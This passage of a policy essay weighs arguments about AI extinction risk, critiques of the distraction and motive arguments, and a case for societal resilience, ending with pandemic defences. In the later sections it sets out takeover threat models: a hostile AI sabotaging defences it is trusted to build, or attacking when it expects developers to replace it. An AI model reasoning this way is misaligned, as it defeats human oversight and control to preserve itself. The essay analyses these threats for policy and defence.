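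How much proof we should demand therefore depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which differs between AI policies. Requiring a company to test a model before release does fairly little harm if the model turns out to be safe, while mistakenly banning a technology for decades could be extremely harmful. A person might reasonably find the evidence sufficient for the tests but not for the ban, a position that is hard to express in a debate about whether AI risk is "real".

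### Precaution on both sides

The *precautionary principle* is often used to put the burden of proof on people who create a risk. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is reasonable and fairly modest when applied to AI. It answers critics who want proof of danger before anyone acts, but it still requires the measures to be cost-effective.

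A stronger version would forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. S.K. argues similarly that if a superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia, nobody should build it until the risk was negligible. This is persuasive if waiting would make the risk much lower, because we could still have most of the benefit later. It is less persuasive if the risk would stay the same or a less careful developer would build the system in the meantime.

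The strong version also has trouble with precautions that are themselves dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which could save us from an impact. Leading experts on existential risk advise against developing it because people could also use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth. A rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both building the technology and doing without it.

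Drastic measures against AI could create risks of this kind. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the fear often fades afterwards. A worldwide ban would require governments to monitor computing everywhere and threaten countries that refused to comply, which might lead to war. If a ban reduced the chance of catastrophe from AI by half a percentage point but raised the chance of nuclear war or permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, a cautious person should oppose it.

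On some views, even a peaceful ban could be a catastrophe. Bostrom told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through superintelligence. If he is right, never building it would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Supporters of a ban can reply that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. That reply is strong if the ban is temporary, but S.K. describes Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal as a ban on superintelligence research until alignment is fully solved, and people might never agree that it had been.

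The New Humanist essay recommends laws that are open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which is reviewed regularly, for lacking a firm expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it. By that standard, a two-year pause that lapses unless parliaments renew it is much easier to defend than an open-ended ban. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could support the pause without believing that extinction is imminent.

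## Weak arguments against extinction risk

Anyone who opposes even a two-year pause needs good arguments too. The best critics dispute particular premises, as Thorstad does with instrumental convergence and the RAND team does with the step to extinction. The most common arguments in newspapers and on social media are weaker. Some of them would not change the probability of extinction even if all their factual claims were true.

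### The distraction argument

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Critics who take this view worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

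- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrate on laws about future AI

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could easily explain both the funding and the worry. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument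 implies.

The second premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results.

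The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered much more likely than a catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

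One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper reader can easily worry about two things, but a parliament has limited time and a charity has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by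 Erich Grunewald, who found that organizations working on AI ethics were still receiving money and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. But the review was written well before the autumn of 2026, when extinction took up far more of the news.

Work on present harms and work on extinction risk also compete for some resources. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which could make today's models fairer but might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint that the fears of wealthy countries overlook people in poorer ones, such as Kenyans, who have already been through misinformation wars. It also reports that a committee of the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not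 distract policymakers. Yet the same committee said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

These are reasons to divide money and attention carefully, but they have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since anyone governing AI will have to deal with both.

### Human misuse and negligence

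Another common reply is that the real danger comes from people. The TechCentral.ie column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* accepts that today's AI might help end humanity through autonomous weapons, or by making terrible weapons easier to design, but says that in both cases "the issue is humans". Some experts agree. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

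Swoboda and colleagues describe a good example, in which researchers had designed a system to discover medicines. The researchers showed how easily someone could repurpose it by having it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system followed their instructions, so making it follow instructions more reliably would not have helped.

What Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty begins with the claim that AI can threaten our existence only through human failings such as ignorance, carelessness and greed. We can therefore deal with the threat by dealing with those failings, which we have good reasons to do anyway. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

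The last step doesn't follow. A regulator can't prevent careless use of a very capable system without knowing what counts as careless, which may depend on whether the system could hide its intentions or resist being switched off. Finding out means studying the scenarios we would ignore if we accepted the argument.

The opening claim has trouble with a case that Swoboda and colleagues imagine, in which several research teams each behave sensibly but their discoveries turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But by that standard every technological disaster is due to human failings, and we learn nothing from the claim about how to prevent this one.

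We also cannot assume that people will overcome their failings in time. Driver error contributes to most car crashes, and cars still need seat belts after a century of efforts to improve drivers. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about AI that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which makes it harder to trust humanity to judge the danger correctly.

Blaming people also doesn't make extinction less likely. If a dictator used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, the outcome would be the same as if the AI had chosen to do it. The argument does show that AI could be dangerous even if premise 2 is false, because someone could misuse a perfectly obedient system. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people addressed familiar human limitations, and that recognizing this could lead to better regulation.

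### The motives of the people who warn

Critics often say that AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that companies that train large models have pushed governments to impose heavy regulations on their competitors, including those that give their models away, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. Savage Minds' *The AI Delusion* argues that OpenAI needs people to believe that human-level AI is coming because it expects to accumulate $115 billion of debt by 2029.

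A subtler version accepts that the warnings may be sincere. Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. If he is right, even a sincere warning may be better evidence about the culture of Silicon Valley than about AI.

The interests of people who warn about extinction matter when they ask us to rely on their judgement rather than on an argument we can check. Anyone can check Carlsmith's premises without knowing who pays him. But Hubinger is asking us to rely on his judgement when he gives an estimate of more than 10 per cent, so it is fair to ask whether he has an interest in the answer.

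Even then, a bad motive is at most a reason to disregard someone's testimony, not evidence that it is false. Suppose we initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is very dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn us 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. Her warning should raise our estimate to 25 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25. A salesman who profits from warnings might warn us 90 per cent of the time whether or not the technology were dangerous, so his warning should leave our estimate at 10 per cent.

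Many of the people who warn about extinction have little to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, and many academics and others outside the industry signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Companies also seem to prefer to keep some dangers quiet. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to restrict its staff in this way.

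Commercial pressure can also make people play down a danger. Price cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the rocket boosters, argued for hours that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

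Price concludes that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn them, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. He acknowledges, though, that the engineers were experts on the part that failed, whereas nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports Marcus's complaint that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields they expect extinction to come from. Their lack of expertise is a better reason to discount their testimony than suspicion of their motives, because an honest person can still know nothing about epidemics.

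Companies' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements, particularly when those actions cost them money. Microsoft's announcement of strict limits on its future models cost it little at the time. OpenAI took a more expensive step in autumn 2026, when it announced that it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, as Singal reports. Withholding a product that competitors would gladly replace is unlikely to make money, so the decision counts against the view that all the safety talk is marketing.

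OpenAI's 2026 decision suggests that the company takes some dangers seriously, but not that it expects everyone to die. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. The delay brought it a great deal of publicity, and no disaster followed the release. In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, even a company that didn't believe in extinction risk might have worried about lawsuits.

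People who judge arguments by motive would have to apply the test to both sides. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the critique of the distraction argument with Swoboda, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Nick Clegg, who dismissed talk of existential risk, worked for Meta, which was building AI. We would learn very little about AI by rejecting both men's arguments on those grounds.

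### Past false alarms

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilization through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming. Civilization has survived so far. According to the essay, popular fears of this kind go back only about a century. Even in the 1860s, when trains and factories were changing ordinary people's lives, the closest equivalent was a worry among intellectuals that Britain would run out of coal. The essay suggests that a common social pattern leads people to believe in technological doom, whatever the merits of the particular prediction.

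The record of failed predictions is a good reason to be suspicious of the next one. How suspicious we should be depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases we treat as similar. Thousands of predictions that the world would end have failed, but if we count only warnings that a large share of the relevant scientists took seriously, there are far fewer, and some of those were right. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments phased the gases out and avoided the worst of the damage, so we shouldn't count the warning as a false alarm.

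Some of Palladium's other examples are not clear failures either. Nobody has tested the claim that a full nuclear war would kill everyone, because there has never been one, and global warming is still under way. The prediction of mass starvation from overpopulation is a much clearer failure, because its supporters gave dates, the dates passed and the population kept growing.

Even a long list of false alarms cannot show that a risk is tiny. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in *n* similar trials, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Four false alarms would give 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and a hundred would still give about 1 per cent. The rule is crude, since it assumes that we knew nothing before the first trial and that the trials are alike. But anyone who infers a one-in-a-million risk from past false alarms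 needs a great many of them or some other argument.

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so every prediction of human extinction that people have lived to check must have been wrong. Suppose there are a thousand inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of extinction every century. After five centuries, about 31 would still have inhabitants. If the risk were only 1 per cent a century, about 951 would. In both cases, historians on every planet still inhabited would find that all past predictions of their extinction had failed.

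Our survival may still be some evidence of low risk, since any given planet is more likely to survive if the risk is low, but philosophers disagree about how to interpret our survival. The gap in our evidence also covers only complete extinctions, since smaller disasters leave witnesses. If new technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity, we would know, and none has. That is decent evidence that such disasters have been rare, though it comes from technologies that could not make their own plans.

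Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. A New York Times essay that places AI in a series of recent panics similarly concedes that some will prove more clear-sighted than others, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary, *Gândirea apocaliptică*. We still have to examine the premises to find out which.

### What AI cannot do yet

TechCentral.ie's columnist also writes that AI cannot reason and has no memory or mental model of the world. Savage Minds claims that AI "is not intelligent at all" and that it gets about half of its summaries wrong. These claims may be fair criticisms of particular products, but the argument for extinction risk is about systems that nobody has built yet.

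A weakness in current AI counts against premise 1 only if developers are unlikely to fix it. Some experts think they have found such a weakness. Another respondent to the 2025 survey wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" That may be true, but confident claims about what the current approach cannot do have often proved wrong within a few years.

In 2022 Alexander, Pinker, Marcus and several others argued about GPT-3 by email. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that the model could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed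 that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly.

Alexander accuses Pinker of making the same error three times, beginning in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". That prediction is harder to call wrong, because whether progress looks exponential depends on how one measures it. But the easy questions a model gets wrong have been a poor guide to what its successors will get wrong.

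Pinker has since admitted part of this. He says he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on his letter to Alexander. The AI experts and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Predictions of fast progress have a bad record too. In the 1965 paper that introduced the intelligence explosion, Good wrote that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists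 ten years later.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock as saying that the predictions of people who expect doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock goes too far, since even Narayanan and Kapoor admire the accuracy of Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021. Kokotajlo was mostly wrong about the effects on society, and Hinton was likewise closer to the truth about what AI would learn to do than about what would happen to radiologists. Sceptics have tended to predict the abilities of the next model badly, while enthusiasts have tended to be wrong about how soon AI will change the world.

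Present limits are still useful evidence about present danger. A system that cannot operate a power station cannot keep working without the people who do. A critic who explains why robots will take decades to replace those people has a much better argument than one who points to a chatbot's silly mistake. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, but Talking Points Memo quotes him as finding the account of the companies' dangerous thinking plausible.

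Pinker has admitted he was wrong about AI's capability, but he has not changed his mind about extinction, and he didn't need to. Capability bears on premise 1, while his main objection is to premise 2, because he thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He was still making his case in late November 2026, on a podcast episode that its host, Michael Shermer (2026), titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. But Pinker has also admitted that he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly, a mistake that should worry anyone who thinks the real danger is human negligence.

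## What resilience means and the argument for it

If companies release AI recklessly, some of it will probably do harm, and a society can prepare for that without knowing exactly what will go wrong. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital's backup generator, for example, keeps the lights on whether a storm or a cyberattack caused the power cut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the ability to adapt to this definition. It describes resilience as "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that nobody depends too heavily on any one.

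Most proposals for reducing the danger try to change the AI itself or who has it. Prevention means not building dangerous systems, alignment means getting systems to pursue what people intended, and non-proliferation means limiting who can build or obtain powerful ones. Resilience means changing the rest of society instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. It calls a society resilient if that society is good at adapting. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world, and the paper cites an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

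Bernardi and colleagues still want safer models, but they think controls on models will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule for every model above a fixed level of ability might one day have to cover private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules for the most capable models at any given time may stay practical for longer.

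Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", a definition they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. They want governments to act before a shock as well as clean up after it, so that the shock is less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe. If a powerful model were stolen, for example, the theft itself would injure nobody, and the harm that followed would depend on what the thieves could do with the model.

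### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI harm as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls on AI act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, in three ways. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use rarer, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage when it succeeds.

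Their main example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses AI to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into its computers and sells what he finds to a foreign government. To avoid this, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. To remedy the harm, the company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot be sure which ones to believe.

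The same scheme applies to more ordinary fraud. Suppose a criminal uses AI to imitate a company director's voice and phones the accounts department to demand an urgent payment of £200,000. Banks can discourage such attempts by making it hard to open an account under a false name. The company can defend itself by requiring staff to ring the director back on a known number before paying. If the company pays anyway, a bank can still recover some of the money by quickly freezing the receiving account.

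None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used, or whether he used one. Alignment can't easily replace them, because a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks much the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a plumber. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), say that the most effective defences against phishing are things like email filters, safer browsers and user training, whereas restrictions on writing emails would get in the way of honest people.

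Several imperfect layers can together provide good protection. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, and remedies recover 60 per cent of the stolen money, losses fall to 2 per cent of what they would have been (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4). But if AI then lets criminals make fifty times as many attempts, losses return to their original level. The layers can also fail together, for example if the criminal has taken over the director's phone and answers the call himself.

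Defences therefore need constant revision. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They point out that measures against smoking took decades to arrive even after people widely understood its dangers. A cycle that slow would be of little use against a technology that changes every few months.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes jobs, require human oversight and audits, and remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Removal is a remedy that works only while people still have the power to use it. Extinction cannot be remedied, so protection against it would depend entirely on avoidance and defence.

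### The argument from uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will develop gradually, but their case for resilience is meant to hold even if they are wrong. It has three premises:

1. We do not know how AI will develop.
2. Some measures reduce harm on every plausible path.
3. When we don't know which path we are on, such measures should come first.

If most resilience measures help on every path, it follows that governments should start with them.

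Few people would dispute the first premise. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee, instead of relying on the "false comfort of prediction". They say this applies to slow, diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

In support of the second premise, their original essay sorts resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and equitable labour markets
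- building knowledge and expertise, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators

They call all but the last group "no regret" policies. Spreading AI more widely would help if AI is a normal technology, but they admit it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course.

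People with very different expectations of AI support many of the same measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* in calling for transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI should not currently have autonomous control of critical systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption but rejects their view of AI as just another tool. It suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, because extraordinarily powerful AI would make it even more important not to let defences fall behind.

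This agreement is good evidence for the second premise, but it does not extend to spreading AI more widely. The AI Futures Project doubts that this would make governments better at responding to surprises. It gives the example of a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack, which would presumably be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The third premise is the weakest, because a measure can help on every path without being the most important thing to do. For example, exercise is good for almost everyone, but someone with appendicitis needs surgery first.

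### An invented table of losses

The table uses made-up numbers to show how much depends on the third premise. It gives the losses from three policies in three possible worlds, including the costs of the policies themselves, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (everyone dies).

| Policy | Gradual AI | Fast but controllable AI | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 30 | 70 | 100 |
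| Resilience | 10 | 35 | 95 |
| Hard restriction | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Resilience beats no new policy in every column, so we can prefer it to doing nothing without knowing which world we are in. It also beats restriction in the first two columns, but it does much worse if AI is uncontrollable. To choose between them, we need to know how likely that is. If *p* is the probability of uncontrollable AI and the other two worlds are equally likely, the average losses are:

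Resilience: 22.5 × (1 − *p*) + 95 × *p*

Restriction: 40 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p*

The average losses are equal when *p* is one third, and resilience has a lower average loss than restriction when *p* is smaller. This threshold changes a lot if we change the invented figures.

| Change to the figures | Resilience beats restriction if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Resilience cuts the loss from uncontrollable AI to 75 | 54% |
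| Resilience achieves only half the improvement over no new policy | 9% |
| All losses in the first two worlds are a tenth as large | 5% |

The last row matters because the original figures assume a very large loss from gradual AI. On a scale where 100 is the death of 8 billion people, a loss of 30 is as bad as 2.4 billion deaths. Anyone who thinks gradual AI would do much less damage than that should worry relatively more about the uncontrollable kind. With a threshold of 5 per cent, anyone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover should prefer restriction.

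Resilience may well achieve only half of what its supporters hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why governments have done so little. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). They reply that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, may take only a presidential order, and it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally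 satisfying.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible, but a government choosing a policy today has to consider how well it would carry that policy out. Restriction might also work badly, which would push the threshold back up.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation because they think nobody can justify a value for *p*. They recommend *robustness* instead, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. This counts against restriction, which in the first table is worse than no new policy if AI develops gradually.

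But robustness is only one way to choose without probabilities. A cautious government might pick the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is restriction, at 60 compared with 95 for resilience. Or it might try to limit its regret, which is how much more it loses than it would have under the best policy for the world it turned out to be in. Restriction also has the smaller maximum regret, 30 compared with 35. If resilience could cut the loss from uncontrollable AI to 75, however, its maximum regret would be only 15, and the regret rule would favor it. Governments that refuse to estimate *p* therefore still have to argue about which rule to use, which is just as difficult.

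The table also assumes that a policy does not affect which world we end up in, but releasing models openly might. If *p* is 10 per cent, the average loss is about 30 with resilience and 42 with restriction. Resilience would lose that advantage if it raised *p* above about 27 per cent. Early-warning systems and email filters are unlikely to have an effect that large.

### The objection from superintelligence

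The main objection is that resilience would hardly matter if AI caused human extinction. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* in response to a survey about how people could become more resilient to AI. He complained that the questions assumed humans would still exist. He wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

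His sentence is true in the same sense that a seat belt is useless to someone who dies in a crash. People wear seat belts because they make dying less likely, and resilience might likewise make extinction less likely. Krueger allows that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, but he doesn't think they can reduce it to an acceptable level. So he disagrees with supporters of resilience about the size of the effect, which is the difference between 95 and 75 in the invented figures.

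The AI Futures Project gives reasons to think the effect would be small. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find better solutions. But it expects them to fail against a superintelligence, and illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case you will die whatever you do. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to using an encrypted website, and its own to making sure that Mossad never wants to kill you.

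The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a superintelligence would attack only where we had prepared for it. But Mossad's advantage in the joke comes from concentrating on one person. It could not kill everyone in the world, which an AI would have to do to cause extinction. The comparison fits loss of control better than extinction, because an AI might need to defeat only a few governments and companies to gain power.

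The AI Futures Project also argues that investing in defence cannot help if the defenders' AI is misaligned too, like the American and Chinese systems that side with each other in *AI 2027*. It concedes in a footnote that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned. The objection is therefore strongest if alignment is so hard that every powerful system ends up misaligned.

### Taking away the means of attack

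Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that even a hostile superintelligence needs some way to attack, and that people can make each method less likely to work. Better defences against disease, hacking and manipulation would protect people from a hostile AI as well as from terrorists and criminals. He says we can reduce the leading AI's power to eliminate everyone else by strengthening these defences and making sure no single system gets too far ahead.

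Vitalik Buterin names three conditions for success. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. It also must not control information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could go either way and is unusually optimistic about the other two. For example, he hopes people will have their own AI to help them recognize manipulation. Yudkowsky, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks where he can find the AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why nobody built it beforehand. This is a fair objection to expecting defences to appear without deliberate effort.

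Buterin also argues that defences do not have to be perfect to deter an attack. Suppose an AI already has most of what it wants, worth 90 out of 100 to it. A successful attack would give it 100, and a failed one would leave it with 0. It would gain by attacking only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent, so defences that gave people a 15 per cent chance of defeating it would be enough. But if the AI expected its developers to replace it next week, waiting might be worth only 10, and it would gain by attacking at any chance of success above 10 per cent. Deterrence is therefore much less reliable against an AI that expects to lose its position soon.

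Kokotajlo concedes in the same discussion that, with enough preparation, a friendly rival AI could foil any particular method of attack. He doubts such a rival would exist, because he expects power to be highly concentrated by then, and he thinks even a six-month lead could be decisive. He also worries that a hostile AI that people trusted could sabotage their defenses by running many impressive defensive projects and neglecting only the ones that would stop it.

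Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replies that a six-month lead may not matter much when building physical infrastructure takes years. He suggests that developers ask human experts for their own list of the fifty best defensive projects and become suspicious of the AI if it has missed a great idea. Kokotajlo answers that outside experts could list ten reforms that OpenAI should make today, and that few people would treat its failure to make them as proof of bad intentions.

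He is probably right that sabotage would be hard to spot once everyone relied on a hostile AI for protection. But some of the most useful defences don't need AI. An air filter or a hand-operated valve at a waterworks could still work even if every AI system in the world were misaligned. A government that trusted a hostile AI might still let it remove such defences, or let them fall into disrepair. They would help most against an AI that had escaped human control but did not yet run the government, and only if people had installed them beforehand.

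## Resilience against pandemics and cyberattacks

No government can prepare for everything a hostile AI might try, but pandemics and cyberattacks are sensible places to start because people who disagree about superintelligence agree that both are dangerous. RAND's team could not rule out engineered disease as an extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the warnings of extinction, but they write in AI as Normal Technology that governments have badly neglected both threats and that AI will amplify them. Cyberattacks are unlikely to kill everyone by themselves, but they are one of the more plausible ways for an AI system to gain power that nobody gave it.

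### How to interrupt an outbreak

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each patient infects. If the number is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, and the tenth round of infection produces about 59,000 new cases (3¹⁰). If the number is below 1, the outbreak shrinks and eventually dies out.

Several modest measures can together bring the reproduction number below 1. Suppose cleaner indoor air prevents 40 per cent of infections, masks prevent 30 per cent of the rest, and finding and isolating patients prevents 30 per cent of what remains. The reproduction number then falls from 3 to about 0.9 (3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7). If any one of the three measures were missing, the outbreak would keep growing. These percentages are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to reject a measure because it wouldn't stop an outbreak alone.

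*Disease surveillance* means looking for outbreaks before hospitals fill up, for example by testing sewage or arriving air passengers. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. If each infected person infects three others on average and each round of infection takes five days, a warning ten days earlier reaches officials when there are a ninth as many new cases.

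Cleaner indoor air protects against diseases that spread through the air. If a system replaces or filters the air in a classroom six times an hour instead of once, the amount of virus floating in it falls to roughly a sixth. Nobody has to identify the virus first or remember to do anything. But cleaner air gives less protection to someone talking face to face with a patient, and none against contaminated food.

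Protective equipment matters most for people who can't stay at home. A well-fitting respirator removes about 95 per cent of fine particles from the air its wearer breathes, and reusable models can be stored for years. In a very deadly pandemic, respirators could keep nurses, lorry drivers and power-station engineers at work, so that the pandemic did not also cause a famine. They would also help isolated communities stay uninfected, which was the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's disease scenario.

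Vaccines arrive later. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and one company designed a vaccine within days. But no Western regulator authorized a fully tested vaccine until December, because most of the work lay in trials and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days by preparing factories and trials in advance.

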